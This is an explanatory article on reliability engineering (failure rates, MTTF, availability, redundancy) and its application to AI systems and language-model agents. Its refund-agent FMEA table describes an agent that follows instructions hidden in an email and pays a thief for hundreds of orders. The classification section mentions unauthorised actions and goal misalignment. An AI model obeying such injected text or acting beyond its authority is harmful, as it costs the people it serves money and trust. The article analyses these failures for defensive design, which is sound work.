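# Reliability engineering concepts applied to AI systems: failure modes, failure rates, fault tolerance and availability

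## The classical concepts of reliability engineering and how they connect

Reliability engineering deals with how systems stop doing what people need of them, how often that happens, and how designers and operators can make failures rarer or shorter. Its main terms are function, fault, failure mode, failure rate, redundancy, repair and availability. Formulas relate the measurable quantities, so an engineer who knows two or three of them can usually calculate the rest. The field developed around machines whose parts break, but engineers now use the same terms for systems built on learned models, such as driverless cars and language-model agents (programs in which a language model carries out a task over many steps). Whether the formulas still hold for these systems depends on the assumptions behind them.

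The oldest of the formulas comes from German missile work in the Second World War. According to a handbook from NAVSEA, the US Navy's ship-systems command, the V-1 team adopted Eric Pieruschka's idea that if one element survives with probability 1/x, then n identical elements all survive with probability (1/x)ⁿ. Engineers often call this Lusser's law, after the reliability pioneer Robert Lusser. Two groups later worked to standardize the vocabulary. Computer scientists formed a joint committee on terminology in 1980, and its work led to a widely used taxonomy in 2004. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical technology, published the dependability part of its *International electrotechnical vocabulary* in 2015, replacing most of a 1990 edition, and keeps the definitions in an online database called Electropedia.

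### Function and exposure

The classical concepts all start from the required function, which is what the system is supposed to do. Under Electropedia's *required function* (2015), this includes what a purchaser could fairly expect even if nobody wrote it down, and also what the system must not do. A lift, for example, must carry people between floors and must not open its doors onto an empty shaft.

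A failure exists only relative to a required function, as Rausand notes at the outset of *System Reliability Theory*, and the function usually comes with a performance requirement. For example, a safety valve that must close within ten seconds has failed if it closes in twelve, though a bystander would see a valve working normally. If the requirement were fifteen seconds, closing in twelve would not be a failure.

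A reliability figure must also specify the system's exposure, or how much it is used. Exposure is usually measured in hours, but Electropedia's *reliability* (2015) also allows operating cycles or distance run, so long as the unit is clear. For a system that mostly waits, such as a fire alarm, the natural unit is the demand, which is one occasion on which the system must perform its function. The Electropedia entry also defines reliability under given conditions, including the mode of operation, the stress on the item, its environment and its maintenance. A claim that a pump is "99% reliable" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the pump must do, for how long, and under what load.

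### From fault to error to failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between failures, errors and faults. A system's service is its behaviour as its users perceive it, and a failure is the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

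Suppose a programmer writes a payroll program that gives every year 365 days. The mistake in the code is a fault, and in most years it lies dormant. In a leap year, a calculation for 29 February activates it and puts a wrong number in memory, which is an error. The service fails when that number reaches a payslip. Laprie, in *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, calls the step from fault to error activation and the step from error to failure propagation. The third step, causation, occurs when one system's failure becomes a fault for the next, as it would if a tax office's computer read the wrong number from the payslip.

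The chain from fault to error to failure can stop at any point. The input that activates a fault may never arrive. An error may cause no failure because the program overwrites the wrong value before using it, or because a spare component supplies the right one. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish solid faults, which engineers can reproduce systematically, from elusive faults, which they cannot. Most of the faults left in large, complex software are elusive, because only a rare combination of internal state and outside requests activates them.

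The IEC uses the same words in a different order. In Electropedia's *failure* (2015), a failure is a "loss of ability to perform as required", an event that results in a fault. A fault, in Electropedia's *fault* (2015), is the state of being unable to perform. When a motor burns out, the burning out is the failure and the burnt-out state is the fault. The two schemes overlap, since the 2004 scheme also turns a component's failure into a fault of the larger system, and the IEC includes faults that come from a deficiency in specification or design. But "loss of ability" fits software badly. The payroll program had been unable to handle 29 February since its release, so it had not lost that ability when it failed. A note in Electropedia's *failure* (2020), part of the IEC's lighting vocabulary, excludes items consisting of software only. The 2004 order is easier to use for computing systems,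 where the fault is the defect, the error is the wrong internal state, and the failure is what a user can observe.

Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against the function itself rather than its written specification. A service can meet every line of its specification and still be unacceptable to its users, in which case the fault lies in the specification. They accept the drawback that failures then "can be subjective and disputable" and that someone may have to judge whether one has occurred, sometimes only after the damage is visible.

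A failure mode is the way a failure occurs. Electropedia's examples include "does not open" for a valve, "does not start" for an engine, and, for software, a timeout that comes earlier than required. The mode is distinct from the cause and the effect. For example, a valve may not open because of corrosion, and the basement may flood as a result. This distinction lets engineers count failures by mode, and rank the modes by the harm they do, before they know the causes.

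### Reliability, hazard and mean time to failure

Let T be the exposure at which an item first fails. Nobody can say in advance what T will be for a particular item, so engineers treat it as a random variable. The reliability function is the probability that the item gets past t:

R(t) = P(T > t)

By the usual convention, the item works at the start, so R(0) = 1. The probability that it has failed by time t is F(t) = 1 − R(t), and the derivative f(t) = −R′(t) is the probability density of the time to failure.

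The hazard, written λ(t), is the chance of failing in the next small stretch of exposure, given no failure so far, divided by the length of that stretch. Electropedia lists "force of mortality" among its other names, a term from actuarial work, where the same quantity describes people. As the stretch shrinks to zero,

λ(t) = lim [F(t + Δt) − F(t)] / [Δt · R(t)] = f(t) / R(t)

Division by R(t) is what supplies the "given no failure so far". Since f(t) = −R′(t), the hazard equals minus the derivative of ln R(t), and integrating from 0 to t gives reliability back:

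R(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(u) du)

This holds for any hazard that has an integral. If the hazard is a constant λ, the integral is just λt, and

R(t) = exp(−λt)

The mean time to failure, MTTF, is the expected value of T. Integration by parts turns it into the area under the reliability curve, and in the constant case that area is

MTTF = ∫₀^∞ R(t) dt = 1/λ

A server with an MTTF of 720 hours (30 days) and a constant hazard has a failure rate of λ = 1/720, or about 0.00139 failures per hour. Its chance of running without failure is exp(−24/720) = 96.7% for a day, exp(−168/720) = 79.2% for a week, and exp(−1) = 36.8% for 30 days. So nearly two in three such servers fail before the MTTF. The median time to failure is 720 × ln 2, or about 499 hours, which is lower than the mean because a minority of long-lived servers pull the average up.

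A constant hazard also means that a machine's age doesn't affect its chance of failing in a given period. A server that has already run for 500 hours has the same 96.7% chance of surviving the next day as a new one. This is a strong assumption about a machine, and the reciprocal rule, MTTF = 1/λ, depends on it. Electropedia's *mean operating time to failure* (2015) restricts the rule to items with a constant failure rate, and extends it to repaired items only if they are "as-good-as-new" after repair.

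The hazard as defined here concerns a single failure, but a repaired item can fail repeatedly. For repaired items, the IEC has a separate quantity, the failure intensity, which Electropedia gives as the expected number of failures per unit of time, without the condition that the item has survived. The two quantities are equal when the hazard is constant, repair time is negligible and repair is perfect, but otherwise they can differ. Engineers call both of them the "failure rate", and they also use the term for the number of failures in a log divided by exposure.

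### The bathtub curve

Real hazards seldom stay constant over a product's whole life. The standard model is the bathtub curve, which IEEE's *Early Life* divides into three regions. The hazard falls at first as defective units fail quickly, stays roughly flat through the useful life, and rises again as materials wear out. In electronics, the early failures come from discrete defects that arise in wafer processing, assembly or handling and show up only under operating stress.

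One common formula covers all three shapes. The Weibull distribution has the reliability function R(t) = exp(−(t/η)^β), where η sets the time scale and β the shape, and its hazard is

λ(t) = (β/η) · (t/η)^(β−1)

The hazard falls over time when β is below 1, stays constant when β equals 1 (the exponential case), and rises when β is above 1.

The curve usually falls at first because weak units fail early, not because machines get better with use. HotWire, a reliability newsletter, stresses that the curve describes a whole population of products, not the life of any one of them. Suppose 5% of the units in a shipment have an MTTF of 50 hours and the other 95% have an MTTF of 5,000 hours, each unit with its own constant hazard. At the start, the hazard of the shipment is 0.05/50 + 0.95/5,000, or 0.00119 per hour. After 200 hours, nearly all the weak units have failed, and the hazard among the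 survivors is about 0.00022 per hour, less than a fifth of the initial value, though no unit has improved. Manufacturers use this effect in burn-in, running the units for a while before sale so that the weak ones fail in the factory.

It is often unclear how much of the curve applies to a given product. Texas Instruments' *Reliability terminology* states that there is rarely enough short-term and long-term failure data to calibrate a bathtub curve, so manufacturers estimate with models instead. Reliability Analytics' *Bathtub Curve*, which draws on a US military handbook, raises the question of whether mostly electronic equipment ever reaches the wear-out region. Software has no material to wear out, but Avižienis and colleagues describe software aging, in which a running program accumulates leaked memory, unreleased locks and rounding errors until it slows down or stops. Unlike wear in a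 bearing, these effects generally clear after a restart.

The exponential formula therefore applies to the flat stretch in the middle, but people use it far more widely because it needs only one number.

### Repair and availability

A repaired machine alternates between up time and down time. Over n cycles it accumulates about n × MTTF of up time and n × MTTR of down time, where MTTR is the mean time to repair. The share of time in which it delivers its service therefore settles, in the long run, at

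A = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR)

If the server runs for an average of 720 hours between failures and takes 2 hours to repair, its steady-state availability is A = 720/722 = 99.72%. Over a year of 8,760 hours, it would fail about twelve times and be down for about 24 hours.

The formula gives a long-run average, and a short record can look quite different. Quanterion's *Availability and Operational Readiness* (2023) works through a product with 100 hours between failures and half an hour per repair, for which the formula gives 99.5%. If the product happens to fail in its first 25 hours and takes an hour to fix, its measured availability for that period is 24/25, or 96%. Another 25 hours without failure bring the figure up to 98%. Neither record contradicts the formula. For this reason NASA's *Availability* separates the probability of being up at one instant, the average over a mission, and the limit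 as time grows large. With constant rates λ for failure and μ = 1/MTTR for repair, the probability of being up at time t is

A(t) = μ/(λ + μ) + [λ/(λ + μ)] · exp(−(λ + μ)t)

The server's availability starts at 100% and is almost down to 99.72% after ten hours. The availability measured from a single server's log gets close to that figure only after many failures.

Calculated availability also depends on what counts as repair time. The IEC now reads MTTR as "mean time to restoration" and has deprecated "mean time to repair", according to Electropedia's *mean time to restoration* (2015). Electropedia's *time to restoration* (2015) measures from the instant of failure, or from detection if the time of failure is unknown. If the technician needs 2 hours, but the server has been producing wrong results for 10 hours before anyone notices, the down time is 12 hours and the availability is 720/732,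 or 98.4%. An operator who counts only from the support call will report 99.72%. Definitions of MTBF, or mean time between failures, also differ. Some standards count only operating time, which gives 720 hours for the server, while IADC Lexicon's *Mean Time Between Failures* records an oil-industry usage that includes the repair and gives 722. The difference matters little unless repairs are long.

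A system can have high availability and low reliability, or the reverse. Avižienis and colleagues describe availability as readiness for correct service and reliability as continuity of correct service. The formulas show the difference when applied to the server and two invented systems, each with a constant hazard rate. One is an online service that crashes every hour on average but restarts in one second. The other is a remote pump that runs for a year on average but then waits 30 days for a spare part.

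| System | MTTF | MTTR | Steady availability | Chance of 24 hours without failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server | 720 hours | 2 hours | 99.72% | 96.7% |
| Self-restarting service | 1 hour | 1 second | 99.97% | about 4 in 100 billion |
| Remote pump | 8,760 hours | 720 hours | 92.4% | 99.7% |

The service has the best availability of the three but almost no chance of running for a day without failing. Somebody loading web pages may never notice the failures, but a 24-hour calculation that cannot resume after a crash will in practice never finish. It would do far better on a machine with the pump's figures. Avižienis and colleagues say that an older international definition of dependability centres on availability because that was telephone companies' main concern.

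### Parts in series and in parallel

Systems have parts, and the layout of the parts determines how their reliabilities combine. In a series system every part must work. If the parts fail independently, the probabilities multiply, as in the missile engineers' formula:

R = R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ

Taking logarithms and differentiating turns the product into a sum of hazards, λ = λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ. The US Army Corps of Engineers technical letter *ETL 1110-2-560* (2001) notes that hazards add whatever the components' failure distributions. If a job needs three of the example servers, the combined hazard is 3/720, the MTTF drops to 240 hours and the chance of a day without failure falls from 96.7% to 90.5%. A system that needs a hundred parts, each working with probability 0.99, works with probability only 0.37.

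A parallel system fails only when every part has failed. With independent parts, it is now the failure probabilities that multiply:

R = 1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂) … (1 − Rₙ)

Two servers in parallel, either of which can do the job, survive a day with probability 1 − 0.0328², or 99.89%. Over 30 days without repair, the second server raises the probability of survival only from 36.8% to 60.0%, and the MTTF of the pair is 1,080 hours, only 1.5 times that of one server. Most of the benefit of a second server comes from repairing a failed server before the other fails. If technicians restore each server independently in 2 hours on average, both are down together for a fraction (2/722)² of the time, or about 4 minutes a year, compared with 24 hours for one server.

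Parallel parts are the simplest form of redundancy, which Electropedia's *redundancy* (2015) defines as having more than one means for performing a function. Majority voting among several parts is another form. Redundancy can mask a fault, so that users still receive correct service. However, Avižienis and colleagues warn that masking also conceals the gradual loss of the redundancy itself. If nobody monitors a pair of parallel servers, one may fail without the operators noticing until the other fails too. Designers therefore usually combine masking with error detection.

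The squared terms in these calculations are valid only if failures are independent. That is often a fair assumption for physical faults, since two identical power supplies rarely burn out in the same hour, but it is less safe for two copies of one program. Avižienis and colleagues accept identical copies as a defence against physical faults, and against elusive design faults if the system can return to an earlier state and try again. Solid design faults require separately designed versions, because the same input will trigger the fault in every identical copy.

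### The concept map

The table sets out how the concepts connect and what has to be true for each connection to hold.

| Concept | Relation | Concept | Assumption behind the relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required function | determines what counts as | Failure | Observers can agree on whether the service was correct |
| Fault | may activate | Error | Use of the system includes the triggering condition |
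| Error | may propagate into | Failure | The wrong state reaches the user before anything corrects it |
| Component failure | acts as | Fault of the larger system | The boundary between component and system is clear |
| Failure mode | has | Failure rate | Someone records failures by mode and knows the exposure |
| Hazard | determines | Reliability | Conditions of use stay as stated; for exp(−λt), the hazard is also constant |
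| Constant hazard | has as its reciprocal | MTTF | Age has no effect, and repair leaves the item as good as new |
| Redundancy | masks | Fault | The parts do not fail together |
| Repair | restores | Availability | Someone notices the failure, and the repair works |
| MTTF and MTTR | together fix | Steady availability | The record is long and both means are stable |

Much of the right-hand column amounts to a clear definition of failure, stable conditions, independent parts and a known exposure. Engineers can usually meet these requirements well enough for a pump or a server through specification, testing and record-keeping, and they have long experience of where each one does not hold. All four are harder to meet for a learned model.

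A log that lists only failures is not enough to calculate a failure rate, because the rate also depends on the exposure, or how long the system ran. Twelve failures in a year is one per 730 hours if the server ran continuously, but one per 167 hours if it ran for only 2,000 hours.

Stable conditions matter just as much, even when the machine never changes. Suppose the server's hazard is 1/1,440 per hour under light work and eleven times that under heavy work. With nine hours of light work for every hour of heavy work, the average hazard is 1/720 per hour and the MTTF is again 720 hours. If users then shift to half light and half heavy work, the average hazard rises to 1/240 per hour and the MTTF falls by two thirds, to 240 hours, with the same hardware and software.

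## What counts as a failure of a learned system, and why it is random

A trained model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. In most deployed systems the weights stay fixed between updates, so the model does not wear out as a mechanical part does. The randomness in its failures can instead come from which inputs happen to arrive, faults in the hardware, changes in the world, or chance in how the model produces its output.

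### Random demands on a fixed function

A system can have a failure probability even if the model itself has no randomness at all. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, analyses a neural network that looks for No Entry signs in images from a camera on a taxiing aircraft. The network is deterministic, so if it gets an image wrong once, it will get the identical image wrong every time. But nobody knows in advance which images the camera will capture. Let P(x) be the probability that image x occurs, and let w(x) be 1 if the network's answer to x is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then, summing over all possible images,

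P(failure) = Σ w(x) · P(x)

All the randomness comes from P(x). *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives the same formula for conventional software, where P(x) is the operational profile, a probability distribution that describes how often each kind of demand occurs.

Pai uses this probability to set a requirement for the network. The aircraft system takes twelve images of each sign and confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six. If the network misses the sign in 10% of images, and the misses are independent, the chance of seven or more misses is about 5 in 100,000, which is within the safety target of 20 in 100,000. But the misses may not be independent, because successive images of one sign look alike. If the network misses a faded sign in one image, it may miss it in all twelve. In the extreme case, where the network misses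 either all twelve or none, the system fails to confirm 10% of signs.

Hardware faults are the classical source of randomness, and they can affect a computer that runs a model as they can any other. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gives the example of a component that malfunctions because of radiation. If radiation flips a bit in the memory that holds one of a model's weights, the model may start to give wrong answers.

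A correct answer can become wrong when the world changes, even if the model, the question and the hardware stay the same. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. The language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The answer would have been correct before the procedure changed.

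### Identical prompts, different answers

The remaining source of randomness is the way the system produces its output. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random. Two users who send the same prompt may therefore get a right answer and a wrong one. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens. At temperature zero the software always takes the likeliest token, so identical prompts should produce identical texts.

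In practice, language models often give different outputs for the same prompt, even at temperature zero. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

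The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, whereas subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. When the researchers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip, the results matched to the last bit. This counts against a common explanation for the randomness, that the chip's many cores finish their work in an unpredictable order.

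They traced the variation to other users' requests instead. A server processes several requests together in a batch, and the order in which it adds numbers depends on the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that if the two most likely tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last bit can swap them. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the rest of the text can then differ too.

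All 1,000 texts were identical when new routines kept the order of additions the same for every batch size. But in a test on a smaller model, the improved version of these routines lengthened a job from 26 seconds to 42, a slowdown of 61.5%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% after adding the routines to SGLang, a program for serving language models.

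At temperature zero, all the requests in a batch together determine the server's output, but each user sees only their own request. To the user, the other requests are effectively random, much like the images that happen to reach the aircraft's camera.

Varying outputs are not necessarily failures. Both answers about Feynman's birthplace were correct, because Queens is part of New York City. On harder tasks, the variation can determine whether an answer is right. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes tests in which models always chose the most likely token, under twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of up to 9% with a 16-bit number format, and almost none with a 32-bit format. Rounding also matters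 at higher temperatures. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), its effect is negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

To cover systems like these, the failure formula needs one change. Instead of w(x), which is either 0 or 1, it needs q(x), the chance that the response to demand x is a failure:

P(failure) = Σ q(x) · P(x)

Two systems can both have a failure probability of 10% but fail in very different ways. One might always fail on a particular tenth of its demands and never on the rest, while the other might fail a tenth of the time on every demand. Retrying a failed demand would often work on the second system but never on the first.

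### The dispute over systematic faults

Many safety engineers reserve failure rates for hardware. The numerical targets in IEC 61508, a functional-safety standard for electronic systems, concern random hardware failures. The standard treats software failures as systematic, meaning that the same circumstances always produce the same failure until someone changes the design. Pai explains that civil aviation's software guidance also deliberately avoids failure probabilities, and instead requires more rigorous development where a failure would do more harm. Khlaaf applies this view to machine learning, arguing that methods built for random hardware failures cannot uncover the design problems behind systematic ones.

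Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, argue that the word "systematic" describes how a fault causes a failure, not when failures happen. A program that fails on an input will fail on it every time, but its users don't know which untried inputs will make it fail or when those inputs will arrive. Because of this uncertainty, Littlewood and Strigini conclude that engineers need probability to describe software failures, just as they do for hardware.

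Evidence from IBM supports them. In a 1984 study of nine large software products, which Zhao discusses, Adams found that about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Zhao calculates that removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. These were all design faults, but their failure rates were very different.

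Elusive design faults, which engineers cannot reproduce at will, can also look random. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, notes that some failures depend on what other programs on the same computer are doing. The batch effect in language models is a recent example.

Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reject much of this reasoning. They object in particular to treating software as a Bernoulli process, a series of independent trials with a constant probability of failure. Their examples include a program with a 16-bit counter that works 65,535 times and fails on the next run, and a program that mishandles 29 February. If the second program started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without failure and then fail on 29 February 2020.

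*A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2022) calls the leap-day case a textbook mistake, because the assessor should have sampled from all the dates on which the program would run. It accepts that a Bernoulli process is sometimes the wrong model and points to alternatives. *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (Ladkin, 2022) adds that the examples do not meet the conditions for a Bernoulli process. Littlewood and Strigini find those conditions plausible for a nuclear reactor's protection system, since demands may come a year apart. The software-based primary protection system at the Sizewell B reactor was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000, and statistical testing eventually demonstrated this with high confidence.

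Littlewood and Strigini are right that design failures can have probabilities. The leap-day example still shows a practical weakness in their method, because an assessor will sample the right dates only after realising that the date matters. Khlaaf's concern is also valid, since a designer cannot work out what to fix from a failure rate alone. For this reason, Zhao distinguishes testing to find faults, which deliberately favours difficult cases, from testing to estimate reliability, which has to reflect ordinary use.

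### The operational profile and the operational envelope

An assessor needs to know the operational profile to turn uncertainty about demands into a failure rate. Littlewood states that test cases must be statistically representative of the cases that arise in use, and that results from one environment cannot predict reliability in another.

The effect can be large for a language model. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. If 80% of a user's questions resemble the first test and 20% resemble the second, the expected failure rate is 0.8 × 9.1% + 0.2 × 44.8%, or 16.2%. For a user with the opposite mix, it is 37.7%.

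An operational envelope sets the limits of use within which a reliability claim is meant to hold. Khlaaf borrows the idea from automated driving, where engineers call it the operational design domain, and argues that general-purpose models are hard to assess partly because nobody has defined an envelope for them. An envelope for a driverless car might include city streets by day and by night. To calculate a failure rate, the assessor also needs the operational profile, which includes how much of the driving takes place at night.

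A chatbot's profile is harder to establish than a reactor's. Zhao writes that it may have to cover, among other things, the users' languages and expertise, the earlier conversation and the documents the system retrieves. Records of rare but important tasks are sparse, and privacy rules limit what operators can collect. Prompt layout can matter too. Zhao cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. A profile that records only "billing questions, 40%" could therefore miss most of what determines the failure rate. It would also give little information about attackers, who can choose their inputs to defeat the system's defences.

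### Wrong answers, bad methods and refusals

The formula also assumes that someone can tell whether a response is a failure. A wrong answer is the clearest case. Zhao recommends grading failures by severity, because an awkward phrase in a chatbot's reply is a much smaller problem than wrong advice about a bill.

A right answer may count as a failure if the system reached it in an unacceptable way. Pan and colleagues include correct answers that follow invalid reasoning, as well as unauthorised actions and breaches of privacy. There is a good case for this, since a lucky guess is poor evidence that the system will answer later questions correctly. But the reasoning is difficult to check. Pan and colleagues warn that a model can produce a fluent explanation after the fact, so a convincing explanation does not prove that the model reached its answer that way. Unauthorised actions are easier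 to score if the system logs them.

Refusals are the most disputable case. Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and either abstains or passes the question to a person. Under this rule alone, a system that abstained from every question would get a perfect score, so the definition of the required function must also specify which questions the system should answer. For Zhao, that choice depends on the users' requirements. The choice can change which model looks more reliable. In a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues, summarised by Zhao, models with extra training to follow instructions gave correct answers more often than models without it, but they also avoided fewer questions and gave more wrong answers that sounded plausible.

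Even when failure is clearly defined, the judge can be wrong. Human raters disagree, and language models that act as judges can favour longer answers or their own. Changing the judge may therefore change the measured failure rate even if the service stays the same.

### One log, two failure rates

Suppose a company's chatbot handles 1,000 conversations about bills. Under definition A, the chatbot succeeds if it gives the customer a correct answer. Under definition B, it fails if it gives an answer that is wrong or not checked against the customer's account, but it may pass the customer to staff.

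| Outcome | Conversations | Definition A | Definition B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, checked against the account | 850 | Success | Success |
| Correct answer, without checking the account | 20 | Success | Failure |
| Passed to a member of staff | 100 | Failure | Success |
| Wrong answer | 30 | Failure | Failure |
| **Failure rate** | 1,000 | **13%** | **5%** |

The company then makes the chatbot more cautious. In the next 1,000 conversations it gives 785 checked correct answers, 5 unchecked correct answers and 10 wrong ones, and passes 200 customers to staff. The failure rate rises to 21% under definition A and falls to 1.5% under definition B.

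Definition A suits a company that wants to know how much work the chatbot saves its staff, while Definition B suits one worried about the consequences of bad advice, such as Air Canada, which was taken to a tribunal after its chatbot gave a customer inaccurate information about bereavement fares. If the company chooses its definition after seeing the log, it can report either an improvement or a decline.

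### Failure definition, envelope and evidence

Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, the operating conditions it covers, and evidence. The evidence includes tests before release and monitoring afterwards, and it remains valid only while the conditions of use stay materially the same.

Zhao's hypothetical standard for a billing chatbot is an example of such a claim. It defines a serious failure as materially incorrect advice, disclosure of private account information or a false report that the dispute is resolved. The claim covers one version of the service and billing disputes from a specified group of customers. The company may accept that version only if it has 95% confidence that fewer than 2.5% of conversations end in a serious failure. Zhao supposes an estimated rate of 1.8% with an upper confidence bound of 2.9%,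 so the evidence is not enough to accept the version.

Pan and colleagues think the established methods of reliability engineering still apply to AI systems, as long as engineers reinterpret some of the terms. The table follows their list.

| Classical method | Use for AI systems | What engineers must reinterpret |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability over time, R(t) | Probability of performing the function for a stated period within the envelope | The function now includes reasoning, retrieval, tool use and coordination |
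| Failure modes and effects analysis, with failure reporting | Listing possible failures, recording incidents and correcting their causes | Failures can lie in interfaces, memory or conduct, and incident reports need exposure figures |
| Accelerated testing | Running more tasks, corrupting inputs or making the environment harsher | Stress can mean reworded queries, unbalanced training data or malicious content |
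| Change detection | Watching a stream of results for shifts | Successive results may depend on each other |
| Recurrent-event models | Analysing repeated failures | Exposure may be miles, task-hours or tool calls, and counts may vary more than simple models allow |
| Reliability growth models | Tracking whether fixes reduce failures | Retraining, a policy change or a tighter check counts as a repair |
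| Reliability case | Setting out the written argument for a claim | Evidence expires when the model, its documents or its tools change |

Applying the last row could be expensive. A pump can keep the same design for years, but an operator may change a chatbot's instructions or documents every week. Pan and colleagues would have the operator record each change and retest the parts it affects.

Their programme builds on SMART, a framework that Hong, one of the three authors, proposed with other colleagues in 2023. The letters stand for structure, metrics, analysis of failure causes, reliability assessment and test planning. Engineers first divide the system into modules and interfaces, then define the failures to count and the factors that may cause them. They assess reliability by treating failures that interrupt the service as repeated events, and plan tests that make rare, severe failures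 more likely to appear.

Pan and colleagues illustrate the approach with driverless cars and an image classifier. California's public records give the number of times each car left autonomous mode and the miles it drove. Pan and colleagues know of no comparable field records for agents that use tools. Registries of agent incidents exist, but they don't record how much the agents were used.

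## Failure modes: classifying them and ranking them

Incident reports can show the different ways a system fails, even when they lack the exposure figures needed to calculate a failure rate. Engineers list these failure modes in a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a worksheet that records how each function of a system could go wrong, why, what would happen next and how anyone would notice. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, lists FMEA among the basic tools for designing safety-critical systems.

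### An FMEA for a refund agent

Suppose an online shop uses a language-model agent to handle refunds. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order, applies the shop's policy and sends a request to a payment service.

The shop's engineers start by listing the agent's functions, one of which is to pay the customer the correct amount. They then look for the failure modes of each function. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) reports FMEAs of a text-to-image system and sorts the failure modes by whether a function was lost, fell short, went too far or did something unintended. For the refund, these might be no payment, too small a payment, too large a payment and a payment to the wrong person.

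For each mode, the engineers write down the effect, the cause, the means of detection and the controls that prevent the failure or limit the damage. Three rows of the shop's worksheet might look like this:

| Function | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Detection | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the correct amount | The refund is too large | The model overlooks a discount when it works out what the customer paid | The shop loses a few dollars | A nightly program compares refunds with orders | Ordinary code calculates the amount, and the agent cannot change it |
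| Pay each refund once | The customer receives two payments | The payment service is slow to confirm, so the agent sends the request again | The shop loses the price of one order | The accounts software flags two refunds for one order | Each refund has a unique number, and the payment service rejects repeats |
| Pay only people who are owed money | The agent pays a thief for hundreds of orders | The agent follows instructions hidden in an email, and its account can pay out on any order | The shop loses a large sum and may never recover it | An alarm goes off when hourly payouts are unusually high | The agent can refund only the order under discussion, and only to the original card |

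The first row describes a common problem. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on simulated customer-service tasks and checked whether they broke any of four rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

The cause column is harder to fill in for a learned model than for a pump. If a pump leaks because of a worn seal, a technician can replace the seal. "The model overlooks a discount" describes an error but not its cause, and nobody can point to the weights that produce it and repair them. The National Academies conclude that perception systems built with machine learning will never be perfect, and that the design of the whole system must allow for this. The same applies to the refund agent, so all three controls in the table are outside the model.

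### Four classifications of AI failures

Engineers filling in an FMEA can consult published lists of failure modes. Four recent classifications cover AI agents, and each sorts failures by a different criterion.

Pan and colleagues sort failures into four levels. Level 1 covers technical components, such as a model that makes a wrong prediction or a tool that stops responding. Level 2 covers the agent's operational loop of observing, planning and acting. An agent that skips a check or retries a payment without limit fails at this level, even if each of its outputs looks plausible. Level 3 covers the agent's conduct, including unauthorised actions and privacy breaches. Level 4 covers networks of agents and their governance, where a failure might come from conflicting incentives or from facts lost when one agent summarises them for the next.

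*From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (Lin and Zhang, 2025) sorts failures by the layer of technology in which they arise. The 11 layers are, in order, hardware, power, system software, AI frameworks, models, data, applications, execution, monitoring, learning and the AI agent. Hallucination, in which a model produces a plausible but false output, belongs to the model layer. Goal misalignment, in which an agent's objectives diverge from what people intended, belongs to the agent layer. Failures can spread between layers, as when a memory error in the hardware corrupts a model's weights.

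The stack is most useful to an organisation that runs its own computers, because one that rents a model over the internet cannot inspect the first four layers. The layers also vary widely in breadth. Power supplies have their own layer, while planning, goals and conflicts between agents share one.

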